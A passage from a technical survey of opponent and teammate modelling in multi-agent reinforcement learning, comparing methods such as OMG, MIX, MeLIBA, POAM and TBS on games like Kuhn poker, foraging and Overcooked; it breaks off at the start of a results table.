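The agents in these tests had trained together and could see the whole grid. Raileanu and colleagues left two settings for future work, playing with new agents and playing with agents whose abilities differ from the ego agent's. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments* (2024) describes a later method that also infers other players' goals and updates its beliefs about them within and between episodes.

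### Future states as subgoals

In many games nobody can list the possible goals in advance. *Opponent Modeling based on Subgoal Inference* (Yu, Jiang and Lu, 2024) introduces OMG, a method that instead predicts a subgoal, defined as a state that will occur a few steps later.

One argument for predicting subgoals is that a destination is easier to predict than the route to it. An agent that moves two squares up and two squares right can do so in six orders. If all six are equally likely, even a perfect predictor of the route has a cross-entropy loss of 1.79 (ln 6), while a perfect predictor of the destination has a loss of zero. For four squares up and four right, there are 70 routes, and the route loss rises to 4.25. Subgoals may also help with unfamiliar agents, because a new policy can be a new combination of subgoals that the ego agent has met before.

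During training, OMG has to decide which future state to label as the subgoal. After an episode, it looks at the next H states in the record and uses the ego agent's value function V, which estimates the ego agent's future reward. In a cooperative game, the label is the state with the highest value:

subgoal = argmax V(sₜ, g), over the embeddings g of states sₜ₊₁, …, sₜ₊ₕ

In games where the agents' interests may conflict, OMG picks the state with the lowest value, so that the ego agent prepares for the worst case. A variational autoencoder then learns to infer the chosen state from the history up to step t.

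OMG labels a future state as the other agent's subgoal based on its value to the ego agent, without considering the other agent's preferences. The other agent may or may not have been trying to reach that state. For example, suppose a cook carries a plate past a finished soup on the way to the sink. If the moment beside the soup has the highest value for the ego agent, OMG labels it as the cook's subgoal, even though the cook was only passing.

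Yu and colleagues tested OMG in foraging, predator-prey and StarCraft. In foraging, it scored about the same as methods that predict actions, including LIAM, but finished in fewer steps. In predator-prey, where the ego agent was one of three predators, OMG scored higher than those methods. In StarCraft, the ego agent joined teammates whose policies it had not seen in training. The version that picks high-value states won more often than every other method, while the version that picks low-value states did no better than an agent without a model of its teammates.

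The horizon H also affected the results. With H = 1, the subgoal is the next state, so predicting it is close to predicting an action. Performance fell with H = 10, and Yu and colleagues suggest this is because the labels skip important states. Picking a random state within the horizon as the subgoal also worked less well than picking one with the value function.

The opponent often did not reach the subgoal that OMG predicted. In foraging, it did so at most about 16 per cent of the time, even at the end of training. Yu and colleagues point out that the ego agent reacts to its prediction, which can change where the opponent goes. Even so, this is low for a method that is supposed to benefit from knowing where the opponent is heading. The prediction may help by indicating a general direction, or the gain may come partly from how OMG trains its policy.

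### Letting the game decide

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues use four prediction targets instead of choosing one in advance. Their method, MIX (Mixer of Intention eXperts), has a separate recurrent encoder for each target, with its own decoder and loss. The targets are the opponent's next action, the opponent's current observation, the state a few steps later, and the ego agent's future reward. As in LIAM, the encoders receive only the ego agent's observations and actions.

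A small network brings the four embeddings to the same length, giving vectors e₁ to e₄. Another, called the gate, assigns weights to them:

z = w₁ ⊙ e₁ + w₂ ⊙ e₂ + w₃ ⊙ e₃ + w₄ ⊙ e₄

The symbol ⊙ means the vectors are multiplied entry by entry. For each entry, the four weights sum to one. If they are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, that entry comes mostly from the encoder for actions. The reward gradient trains the gate along with the policy but doesn't reach the encoders, so each encoder keeps its own prediction task while the gate learns which predictions are useful.

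Three of the encoders minimise squared error. The future-reward encoder uses a contrastive loss of the same form as the one for poker players, but it matches embeddings with rewards instead of with each other. For each moment in a training batch, the loss trains the embedding to match the total reward that the ego agent received over the next few steps (two to ten, depending on the game) rather than the totals that followed other moments. In predator-prey, predicting the same total with a squared-error loss led to noticeably lower returns.

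### Results in four games

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compared MIX with LIAM, OMG, MeLIBA (which predicts actions), and an agent with no opponent model. They tested these in Kuhn poker, predator-prey, foraging, and a football game in which the ego agent has to get past five defenders and a goalkeeper. In every environment except football, they also tested opponents not seen in training.

In Kuhn poker, MIX and LIAM earned more than the other methods, against both familiar and unfamiliar opponents. Each hand lasts only two or three steps, which suits LIAM's focus on the present. In predator-prey, MIX did best against familiar opponents. OMG did poorly, and with the least varied opponents it did worse than the agent with no opponent model. The ego agent sees predators only when they are close, and Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues attribute OMG's failure to the difficulty of reconstructing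 a future state from so little information. In the original OMG paper's predator-prey test, OMG had access to the full state.

In foraging, where both agents see the whole grid, OMG matched MIX when the familiar opponents were fairly similar, and was slightly ahead against unfamiliar opponents in the least varied set. MIX's lead was clearest when the opponents were most varied. MIX also did best in football, but its opponents there all followed the game's built-in program, so the result doesn't show how well it adapts to different opponents. Football is also fully observable, but OMG was less competitive there than in foraging, so partial observability can't be its only difficulty.

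To compare the targets more directly, Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues gave the policy one encoder's embedding at a time.

| Game | Single targets that did well | MIX compared with the best single target |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | Opponent's observation, future state | Slightly worse |
| Predator-prey | Ego agent's future reward | About equal |
| Foraging | Ego agent's future reward | Better |
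| Football | Opponent's next action | Better |

Every target did poorly in at least one game. Predicting future reward worked well in predator-prey and foraging but badly in Kuhn poker, while predicting actions generally did poorly outside football. In poker, predicting the opponent's observation was more useful than predicting its next action, probably because the observation includes the opponent's hidden card. This is counterintuitive, because the hands are so short that one might expect the next action to matter most, as in rock-paper-scissors.

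MIX's advantage over the agent with no opponent model comes partly from memory, since MIX's encoders are recurrent and that agent reacts only to its current observation. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues therefore trained a single recurrent encoder of about the same total size on all four targets. It did worse than MIX in foraging and football. In a version of predator-prey with every predator visible, it did no better than the agent with no opponent model, whereas MIX still outperformed that agent. Four separate encoders seem to add something beyond memory and extra training data. One likely reason is that the four losses can conflict when they train the same encoder.

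MIX is slower than LIAM, taking 5.2 milliseconds per step compared with 2.7, but it can still make nearly 200 decisions a second.

### Why predicting reward says little about wants

An embedding trained on the ego agent's reward may not contain any information about the opponent. To test whether it does, Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify the opponent from the frozen embedding, using 1,600 episodes for training and another 400 for testing. As a control, they trained the same probe on the output of an untrained encoder with random weights.

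In Kuhn poker, predator-prey and foraging, the probe identified opponents from the reward embedding well above chance, and more accurately than from the untrained encoder. In Kuhn poker, accuracy with the untrained encoder was close to chance, so nearly all the information about identity came from training. The probe was also more accurate with MIX's combined embedding than with the untrained encoder in all three games.

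An opponent's identity helps predict reward because some opponents reduce the ego agent's reward more than others. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the ego agent's uncertainty about its total reward, which falls as the embedding shares more information with future rewards. This should help the critic, although a better estimate of future reward doesn't guarantee better actions.

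The same training can discard differences between opponents that don't affect how the ego agent should play. In Kuhn poker, the ego agent moves first, and opponents differ only in how often they bluff with a Jack (the lowest card) and how often they call a bet with a Queen (the middle card). The optimal frequency for both is one third. Other combinations of the two frequencies fall into six regions, each with a single best counter-strategy.

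For example, one opponent might bluff half the time and call 40 per cent of the time, while another always bluffs and calls 60 per cent of the time. The best response to both is never to bluff with the Jack, always to call with the Queen, and to check with the King in the hope of a bluff. This strategy earns nothing on average against the first opponent and 0.17 chips a hand against the second. An embedding that encoded only the opponent's region would let the ego agent play perfectly, but it would not be enough to predict how often the opponent bluffs.

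Such an embedding reveals even less about what the opponent wants. In the cooking game, a partner might block the corridor because it wants to reach the sink, because it is lost, or because it wants to ruin the soup. The ego agent loses the same points in each case, so the reward loss doesn't train the encoder to separate these motives unless they lead to different rewards later. The loss can also separate opponents that have the same goal. Two opponents in foraging may want the same apple, but only one is close enough to be a threat.

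The target also depends on the ego agent's own policy. If the ego agent learns a way around the blocked corridor, it earns a higher reward with the same partner pursuing the same goal, so the partner's embedding has to change. These embeddings can help an agent choose actions, but they are poor evidence about the other agent's goals.

An embedding that contains more information about a policy isn't necessarily easier to use. Wang and colleagues trained one network to play every policy in a population, with an extra input vector that selects the policy. They then gave these vectors to a second network, which learned to respond to each policy. In Leduc poker, the second network's average payoff was 0.26, compared with 0.08 when it received random vectors. Perfect responses would have earned 0.92. Although the vectors determine each policy completely, they provided only about a fifth of the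 possible gain over random vectors. The results also varied considerably between the three training runs.

### Help in training or help in play

A prediction task can improve an agent even if the agent never uses the predictions. *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor, 2019) gave an ordinary actor-critic network an extra output that predicts the other agent's next action. In one version, the policy didn't receive this output, so the prediction loss could affect the policy only by changing the layers they shared, which is why such a task is called *auxiliary*.

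Hernandez-Leal and colleagues tested this version and another in which the policy did receive features of the other agent. They used a task where two agents carry an object together and a small version of the bombing game Pommerman, with partners and opponents that followed fixed policies. Both versions learned more steadily and earned more reward than the same algorithm without predictions.

Adding prediction losses doesn't reliably raise an agent's returns. When Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues added MIX's four prediction losses to an agent without memory, its returns rose in the partially observable version of predator-prey, but not when all the predators were visible.

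If an agent with an opponent model scores higher, the model may have helped the agent learn, or it may be helping the agent predict the opponent during play. Comparing final scores can't distinguish these explanations. Petran and Edelkamp (2027) tried to separate them in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* by removing the model's predictions after training.

### A heatmap of the opponent's destination

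Petran and Edelkamp used a competitive foraging game on an 11 × 11 grid. Two agents race for food, and each item is worth one point, which they split evenly if they arrive together. An agent can see up to two squares away in "thick fog" and up to five in "thin fog". Walls also block its view.

A transformer reads up to 50 of the ego agent's past observations, along with the changes between successive ones. These changes show, for example, the square where the opponent has just disappeared into the fog. The transformer outputs a *heatmap* giving the probability that the opponent is heading to each square.

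The opponent never reports its destination, so Petran and Edelkamp use a program that works backwards through the record of each finished episode to assign labels. If the opponent ate at steps 9 and 20, the first food's square is the label for steps 1 to 9 and the second food's square is the label for steps 10 to 20. If it ate nothing more, the label for the remaining steps is the square where it finished. As with OMG, the label records what the opponent achieved, which can differ from what it was trying to do. If the opponent gave up on a distant apple and ate a nearer one, even the steps it spent heading for the distant one are labelled with the nearer apple's square.

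The program blurs each label so that the loss penalises near misses less. It gives a square at distance d from the target a weight of exp(−d²/2σ²), then rescales the weights to sum to one. The value of σ² falls from 2 early in training to 0.5 by the end, which reduces a neighbouring square's weight from 78 per cent of the target's to 37 per cent. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the blurred label and the heatmap.

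The ego agent's deep Q-network receives the heatmap as an extra map layer, alongside the layers for walls and food. Petran and Edelkamp chose this over a short embedding because a short vector can easily have too little influence next to the network's much larger representation of the map. They also had to pretrain the transformer on games between scripted agents. Otherwise, the early heatmaps were little better than noise, and the Q-network came to ignore them and never learned to use them.

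### Blanking the heatmap

The baseline was the same Q-network without a heatmap. Petran and Edelkamp trained both agents against a *greedy* opponent, which heads for the nearest food it believes is available but gives up if it thinks the ego agent is closer. They then tested both agents against two other opponents. The *simple* opponent picks a random food item and heads for it. The *tracker* sees through the fog, goes to the food item closest to the ego agent among those it can reach first, and waits there to keep the ego agent away.

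They also compared one-step and three-step training for the Q-network. One-step training adjusts each estimate of future reward using the next reward and the network's own estimate for the following step, so errors can spread from one estimate to another. Three-step training uses three actual rewards before relying on an estimate, which made learning much more stable in this game.

For the blanking test, Petran and Edelkamp had the trained agent play with every square of the heatmap set to zero. The agent's lead over the baseline should remain if it came from better training and disappear if it came from predicting the opponent during play. The table shows the lead, in food items per episode, on a map with seven scattered items, where an even share is 3.5.

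| Opponent | Fog | Three-step: normal | Three-step: blanked | One-step: normal | One-step: blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.71 | +0.28 |
| Greedy | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| Simple | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.66 | +0.42 |
| Simple | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 | +1.16 | +0.92 |
| Tracker | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.52 | +0.52 |
| Tracker | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 | +1.13 | +0.87 |

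With three-step training, blanking the heatmap removed the whole lead in five of the six cases, so these agents were using it during play. They also relied on it more when they could see less. Against the greedy opponent, blanking lowered the agent's result by 1.10 items in thick fog and 0.48 in thin fog.

With one-step training, the agent with the heatmap kept some of its lead against every opponent. The baseline often trained badly. In thick fog one of its three runs collapsed, and in thin fog all three ended with less than half of an even share. The agent with the heatmap never collapsed. Much of its lead therefore came from learning a better policy, which still worked without the heatmap.

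However, the drops after blanking probably overstate the benefit from inference. The agent never saw an empty heatmap in training, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input, as with ToMnet's shuffled embeddings. For the same reason, the leads that remain after blanking are conservative estimates of the benefit from training. Replacing the heatmap with one from another episode would give the network a more familiar kind of input.

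The test also can't show why training was steadier. The heatmap summarises up to 50 past observations that the baseline doesn't receive, so the benefit could come from having any kind of memory, as Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge. They had only three training runs per condition, and in several conditions the results differed greatly between runs. They also left the collapsed run out of the thick-fog comparisons for one-step training. The simple opponent was new to the Q-network, but the transformer had seen it in earlier training, so the results don't show that the heatmap works for unfamiliar opponents.

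### When prediction adds little

Against the tracker, the lead shrank to almost nothing once both agents had trained well (+0.12 in thick fog and +0.02 in thin fog). A food-seeking opponent's destination gives the ego agent new information, but the tracker's destination depends on the ego agent's own position, which the ego agent already knows. The heatmap still helped in thick fog, where blanking it lowered the score by 0.37 items. Petran and Edelkamp suggest that it showed the tracker approaching.

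The lead also shrank on a second map, which had five food items close together in the centre. Losing a race for one item matters little there because another is nearby. Wherever the baseline trained successfully, both agents got close to an even share or slightly more, and the lead over the greedy opponent was at most 0.23 items. The only large lead on this map was +0.57, in thick fog with one-step training. Blanking reduced it only to +0.53, so nearly all of it came from steadier training.

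Simpler information can provide some of the heatmap's benefit. When Petran and Edelkamp gave both agents a map of estimated food and opponent positions, the lead over the greedy opponent on the scattered map fell from 0.90 to 0.60 items in thick fog, averaged over the two kinds of training. In thin fog, it fell from 0.96 to 0.04.

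## Cooperating with unfamiliar teammates

Petran and Edelkamp's agents competed for food, so each could gain by predicting where the other was going. Agents that share a reward also have to adapt to each other's habits. *Ad hoc teamwork* means cooperating with competent teammates without joint training or prior agreement. The stranger in the cooking game is one such teammate, and a warehouse with robots from two manufacturers would have many.

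A small game in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* shows why joint training prepares agents poorly for playing with strangers. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, A to D. Bob sees the signal and either guesses the number or passes. He gains 1 point for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong guess, and gets 0 if he passes. They play 16 rounds, and Bob learns the true number after each one.

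If Alice and Bob learn the game together, they settle on one of 24 one-to-one codes and can earn 16 points. A Bob from another training run probably knows a different code. Two random codes agree on one signal in four on average, so he can expect to lose half a point per round and finish on −8. A Bob who knows that the code could be any of the 24 passes the first time he sees a signal and remembers the number. After three signals he can work out the fourth by elimination, so he earns at least 13 points.

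Most researchers studying ad hoc teamwork build a population of training teammates, train an encoder on games with them, and train an ego policy that uses the encoder's embeddings. They then pair the ego agent with held-out teammates and average its returns.

A low return may only mean that the teammate was weak. *JaxAHT* (2026), which describes a software library for these experiments, therefore divides the ego agent's return by that of the teammate's *best response*, the policy that earns the most with that teammate. An ego agent that earns 60 points with a teammate whose best response earns 80 scores 0.75. If it earns 100 points with another teammate whose best response earns 200, it scores 0.5.

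### The embedding as an input to the policy

The simplest way to use an embedding is to give it to the ego policy along with the current observation, as LIAM does. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to teams where the developer controls several agents and the other agents are unfamiliar.

Copying one good policy several times may not be enough for such a team. Wang and colleagues describe a game in which three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. The strangers choose 1 a third of the time. One controlled agent playing with two strangers wins 4/9 of the time whatever it does, so training doesn't favor any policy. If the agent learns to always choose 1, two copies of it will never win. Even the best policy for two identical copies, which is to choose 1 a third of the time, wins only 4/9 of the time.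 But if one controlled agent always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, they win whenever the stranger chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time.

POAM (Policy Optimization with Agent Modelling) trains the controlled agents together, in teams with varying numbers of unfamiliar teammates. Each controlled agent uses LIAM's encoder and loss to form its own embedding of the rest of the team, and POAM becomes LIAM if there is only one controlled agent during training. The critic also learns from the unfamiliar teammates' experience, which helps because they are competent from the start, unlike the controlled agents.

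Wang and colleagues tested POAM in a predator-prey game and four StarCraft battles. The unfamiliar teammates came from five teams, each trained with a different algorithm. In three of the five tasks, POAM ended with higher returns than the same learning algorithm without an encoder. In the other two, battles of eight against nine and ten against eleven, the agents without an encoder learned more slowly but reached about the same returns. Wang and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the embedding contains nothing that a recurrent policy couldn't extract from the same observations. Copies of an agent trained alone did well in only some of the tasks.

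They also paired the agents with teammates from new runs of the same five algorithms. Returns fell for both methods, but POAM had a significantly higher return in three tasks and a smaller advantage in the other two. The new teammates were unfamiliar because separate runs tend to produce incompatible conventions, like Alice and Bob's codes. POAM's results can probably still improve without a better encoder. *Shapley Machine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) changed how training credits each controlled agent for the team's success, and generally outperformed POAM on the same kinds of task.

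An embedding can also guide a *diffusion policy*, which starts from a random action and refines it over several steps. Such a policy can represent several good but quite different actions, such as passing to either of two teammates or shooting. In *PADiff* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an encoder summarises the recent states of the game, and its output adjusts the policy network at each refinement step. Chan and colleagues report an average gain of 35 per cent in predator-prey, foraging and Overcooked, with teammates from a population kept out of training. However, the encoder takes the full state of the game as input, which a player often can't see.

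### Teams that change size

A network with a fixed-length input can't easily handle teammates who arrive and leave during a game. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Höpner and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a *graph neural network*, which treats each agent as a node and applies the same weights to every node. The method is called graph-based policy learning (GPL).

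GPL keeps a separate embedding for each teammate. *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) explains that a newcomer's embedding starts as a vector of zeros and that GPL deletes the embedding of any agent that leaves. The graph network combines the embeddings and predicts each teammate's next action.

A second model estimates how valuable a combination of actions would be for the ego agent. It adds up a value for each agent's action and a value for each pair of actions:

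Q(s, a) = Σⱼ Qⱼ(aⱼ | s) + Σⱼ,ₖ Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ | s)

With five agents and six actions each, a complete table would need 6⁵, or 7,776, values for each state. A sum of individual and pairwise terms needs 30 values for single actions and 360 for pairs. If a sixth agent joins, the table grows sixfold, while the sum gains one individual term and five pairwise terms. The ego agent scores each of its own actions by averaging Q over its teammates' likely actions.

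Rahman and colleagues found that GPL adapted to changing teams and significantly outperformed several alternatives. A longer account, *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022), compares two versions of GPL that differ in how they learn Q. The sum can't represent a benefit that appears only when three agents act together, such as lifting a box that is too heavy for two.

### Acting on an uncertain belief

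A single embedding doesn't show how reliable it is. After two seconds of play, an encoder may output the vector for an onion carrier either because the evidence is strong or because onion carriers are common. An ego agent with an estimate of its own uncertainty can take an action that reveals more about its partner, if the information is likely to be worth the reward the action gives up. A policy that makes this trade-off perfectly, given its prior expectations about partners, is called *Bayes-optimal*.

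*Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MeLIBA, a method for approximating such a policy. MeLIBA represents each partner with two variables, m, which stays the same throughout a game, and mₜ, which can change at every step. This follows ToMnet's division between character and mental state. The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each variable, and the policy receives both. A large standard deviation means that the partner is still largely unknown.

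The encoder and decoder learn by maximising this objective at each step t:

ELBOₜ = E[log p(partner's future actions | m, mₜ)] − KL(qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁)

Here qₜ is the belief about m and mₜ after t steps, and the average E is over samples from that belief. The expression is called the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO) because it is never greater than the log-probability of the partner's future actions. The first term rewards beliefs that predict what the partner will do in the rest of the game. Like the penalty in ToMnet's bottleneck, the second term penalizes distance from a prior, but here the prior is the previous belief instead of a fixed bell curve.

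The full training objective adds λ Σₜ ELBOₜ to the ego agent's expected return, where λ is a weight. As in LIAM, the reward gradient doesn't reach the encoder.

Zintgraf and colleagues first tested MeLIBA against opponents in a game of chicken, where the best strategy is known. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 1 point, and if they crash, each loses 1. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 8. The opponent swerves after the ego agent has swerved once, twice or three times in a row, depending on its type, and the ego agent has 13 rounds to exploit this.

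The ego agent's best strategy is to keep swerving until the opponent's type is clear. The agent can then earn 8 points every two, three or four rounds by swerving just often enough before driving straight. Driving straight too early causes a crash and restarts the opponent's count.

MeLIBA learned this strategy with one number for m and one for mₜ. m separated the three types within a step or two, and mₜ tracked the number of swerves. A version without mₜ did worse because it couldn't track this count. An earlier method did even worse because its policy received a random sample from the belief instead of the mean and standard deviation, so it had no measure of the belief's uncertainty. But a plain recurrent policy with no model of the opponent also found the best strategy quickly.

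The recurrent policy did less well in Treasure Hunt, a cooperative game in which two agents on a 10 × 10 grid take coloured coins to matching banks. Two of the three possible partners collect only one colour and the third alternates, so the ego agent should concentrate on whichever colour its partner is ignoring. MeLIBA scored 10.1, the recurrent policy 7.7 and a policy that couldn't adapt 1.3. The version without mₜ and the earlier method that used random samples also scored about 10, so the gain in this game came from learning to predict the partner, not from the changing variable or the explicit uncertainty.

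These tests used the same three partners in training and evaluation. The opponents in chicken react to the ego agent only by fixed rules, so they are simpler to face than partners that learn during the interaction.

### Choosing among prepared responses

A developer can prepare a separate response for each kind of teammate instead of training one policy to use every embedding. The encoder then only has to select which response to use.

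Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025), in *RecBayes*, trained one policy for each combination of team and task that the agent had met before. A recurrent classifier reads the ego agent's own observations and actions and outputs a probability pₖ for each combination k. The ego agent then mixes the prepared policies in those proportions:

π(a) = Σₖ pₖ πₖ(a)

RecBayes never uses the teammates' actions or the full state, even in training, whereas LIAM and POAM need the teammates' data for their decoders. RecBayes needs a label for each training game, which the developer can supply by recording which team the agent was playing with.

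Ribeiro and colleagues tested RecBayes in foraging and predator-prey games on grids of up to 10 × 10, where the ego agent saw a 5 × 5 window. Teams followed one of three strategies, and the task determined the direction from which each agent had to approach a target. They scored each agent on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is an original member of the team, and called anything above 0.90 near-optimal. One version of RecBayes scored above 0.90 in 10 of 12 cases, and another, whose prepared policies came from an algorithm that learns a world model, did so in 11.

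The scale makes it easy to score well, though, because a random policy takes hundreds of steps to finish. The table shows the average number of steps for the second version on the larger grid.

| Game and what the agent had to identify | Original teammate | Agent told the answer | RecBayes | Random policy | RecBayes score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, task | 9.3 | 21.5 | 33.9 | 411.8 | 0.94 |
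| Foraging, team | 11.5 | 15.2 | 25.9 | 230.2 | 0.93 |
| Foraging, both | 10.3 | 18.8 | 35.5 | 339.0 | 0.92 |
| Predator-prey, task | 12.1 | 16.3 | 59.4 | 457.7 | 0.89 |
| Predator-prey, team | 42.2 | 20.2 | 18.8 | 271.1 | 1.10 |
| Predator-prey, both | 25.0 | 17.9 | 34.4 | 353.0 | 0.97 |

In the first row, RecBayes took more than three times as long as an original teammate and still scored 0.94. A more informative comparison is with an agent that was told the team and task, which shows that having to identify them added between 57 and 264 per cent to the time in five of the six rows. Mixing policies may be part of the reason. If one prepared policy heads north and another south, an agent that is unsure which to follow may go back and forth. RecBayes had trained on all the teams and tasks, so the experiment doesn't test how it would handle unfamiliar teammates.

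*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes TBS, a selector that can handle new partners in Overcooked. It groups the training agents by how well they play together. Each agent learned with a partner, and the similarity of two of these pairs is the combined score of the mixed pairs divided by the combined score of the original pairs. If both original pairs earn 200 points and the two mixed pairs earn 150 and 130, the similarity is 280/400, or 0.7. A clustering algorithm uses these similarities to form the groups, such as three in one kitchen, and reinforcement learning trains a best response to each group.

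To choose among these responses, TBS has a recurrent network for each group and a general network trained on all the groups. Each network predicts which of 44 labelled intentions the partner has. As the general network receives more data on a partner's behaviour, its predictions should come to resemble those of the network for that partner's group. TBS measures how far each group network's predictions have differed from the general network's and plays the response to the closest group. At the start of a game it has no evidence, so it picks a response at random.

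The test partners were ten new agents trained with different random bonuses, which gave them different habits. TBS matched or beat a single policy trained with the whole population in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the players could see only part of the kitchen.

The intention labels seem to matter less than the method's name suggests. TBS performed about equally well with 44, 11 or 6 intentions. It did only slightly worse when it predicted the partner's six basic actions instead, and kept most of the benefit.

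### A teammate inside a world model

An ego agent could also use a teammate's embedding to rehearse with that teammate in a learned simulation. Leroy-Stone (2026), in *Dreaming of Others*, proposes dividing the hidden variables of a world model into two parts:

zₜ = [z_env, z_team]

The first part describes the environment and the second describes the teammate. One decoder reconstructs the ego agent's observation from z_env, and another predicts the teammate's next action from z_team. The loss for the teammate part is

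L = −Σₐ π(a) log π̂(a) + α KL(q(z_team | hₜ) ‖ p(z_team | hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁))

In this formula, π is the teammate's observed behaviour, π̂ is the prediction, hₜ is the model's memory at step t, and α is a weight. The second term keeps z_team from changing abruptly between steps.

To simulate a game, the world model samples a plausible z_team, predicts the teammate's action, and combines it with the ego agent's action to produce the next state. The ego policy can then train with many simulated partners. In the cooking game, for example, it could practise fetching a plate while its partner keeps carrying onions, or while its partner also turns back for a plate.

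Leroy-Stone reports no experiments, so it is unknown whether the two parts would separate as intended. They may not, because the observation that z_env has to reconstruct will often include the teammate. Training would then favor storing information about the teammate in z_env too.

### Why the training population matters

However the ego agent uses an embedding, the encoder can only place a new teammate among behaviours it has seen. Suppose every cook in training either carries onions or washes plates. If a new teammate leaves onions on the counter for its partner to collect, the encoder will probably embed it near the onion carriers, and the ego agent will leave the onions where they are. Observing the teammate for longer doesn't help, because no part of the embedding space was associated with collecting onions from the counter during training.

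Researchers therefore work hard to make the training population varied. *Fictitious co-play* trains several teams from different random starting points and saves copies of each at different stages, which provides partners with different levels of skill. *Maximum entropy population-based training* adds a reward for actions that are unusual in the population. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) uses a version in which the reward for an action is −log of the average probability that the population gives it. An action taken half the time gets a reward of 0.69, and one taken 1 per cent of the time gets 4.6.

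Rewarding agents for being different can also produce useless differences. If an agent gets more reward for cooperating badly with the rest of the population, it may learn to recognise unfamiliar partners and fail on purpose. The CoMeDi method trains teams to be incompatible with one another while discouraging this sabotage.

Training with a larger population also helps, though the benefit depends on the ego agent. In the hardest of the seven Overcooked kitchens, increasing the number of training partners from 5 to 75 raised scores with 25 held-out partners for both TBS and a single policy trained with everyone, but TBS gained more. A single policy may learn behaviour that works acceptably with most partners and never learn to adapt.

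Test teammates often come from the same source as the training teammates. POAM's test teammates came from new runs of the same algorithms, and TBS's came from the same training method with new bonuses. Good results with such partners show that an agent can handle new examples of a familiar kind, but they are weak evidence that it can handle partners outside the range of the training population, including people.

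### Do teammate models beat plain memory?

A recurrent policy can adapt to a partner without a separate model of it. *JaxAHT* tests whether such models help by comparing LIAM and MeLIBA with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm both build on. The library runs on graphics processors and can train 300 copies of LIAM in about two hours, while an older implementation would take an estimated 202 hours. This speed made it practical to try up to 140 settings for each method in each task and choose the best using teammates that appeared in neither training nor the final test.

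The test teammates included hand-written programs, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and policies based on recorded human play. All three methods had the same amount of training, with populations from fictitious co-play and CoMeDi.

In foraging, LIAM and MeLIBA did about as well as PPO. In a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which players see everybody's cards except their own, both did much worse than PPO. In two Overcooked kitchens, MeLIBA did much better than PPO with either training population, while LIAM beat PPO in only one of them.

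*JaxAHT* suggests that Overcooked differs from the other games because its players need complementary roles. If the partner is carrying onions, the ego agent should deliver soup, and vice versa, so the best policy depends heavily on the partner. In the other games, a recurrent policy may learn all it needs from experience, and the extra prediction task may interfere with learning to earn reward. Interference can't be the full explanation for LIAM in its original design, which trains the encoder and the policy separately, but an embedding that keeps changing during training could still make the policy harder to train.

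This comparison is more convincing than most of the earlier ones because every method had the same training budget and a similar search for good settings. But it covers only five tasks, with five training runs per method. It doesn't contradict LIAM's original results, which involved only familiar partners.

The library also compares methods for building the population, and none was best everywhere. Fictitious co-play was among the strongest, although researchers had designed several of the others to improve on it. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled computing resources less carefully. One of the weakest methods, COLE, concentrates on the teammates the ego agent cooperates with worst. But all of COLE's teammates learn by maximising reward, which may leave out many habits that a stranger could have.

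Scores relative to a best response also need some caution, because the best response may be underestimated. For most teammates, the library estimates it by training an agent with that teammate alone, but agents trained with a varied population sometimes did better. Training with many partners can apparently make it easier to play with a difficult one. The final comparison therefore uses the highest return that any agent achieved with each teammate as the estimate.

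### Playing with people

Nearly all of these experiments used artificial partners. *JaxAHT* includes a dataset of 1,299 foraging games played by 180 people, but it uses the recordings to build a human-like policy. Its ego agents never played with the people.

Sheng and Paleja tested their method, influence-based team steering (IBTS), with people. IBTS first trains a varied pool of artificial teams, rewarding an agent for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely, such as putting an onion where the teammate can reach it. A transformer encoder then takes in the recent positions, held objects and actions of everyone on a team. It outputs an embedding and, for each team m in the pool, the probability pₜ(m) that the play comes from that team.

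The machine's policy takes the embedding as an input. During training, it also receives a bonus for steering play towards the habits of better teams. If S(m) is the quality of team m on a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the current play is

Qₜ = Σₘ pₜ(m) S(m)

and the bonus is the increase in Q over the next few steps, or zero if Q falls. Suppose the pool has a good team with a quality of 0.9 and a poor one with a quality of 0.3. If the probability that the play comes from the good team rises from 0.2 to 0.6, Q rises from 0.42 to 0.66 and the bonus is 0.24. Because a fall in Q costs nothing, an agent could in principle collect the bonus repeatedly by letting play get worse and then improving it. The ordinary reward for serving soup works against this.

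Thirty people took part in the study. Ten played Overcooked alone with a machine teammate, and the other twenty formed ten pairs, each with a machine as the third teammate. Everyone played in three kitchens with three machine partners: IBTS, an agent trained by maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), and GAMMA, which learns a generative model of possible partners. The players couldn't talk, and the game advanced only after everyone had chosen a move.

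IBTS had a statistically significant advantage in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size.

| Team and kitchen | IBTS | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
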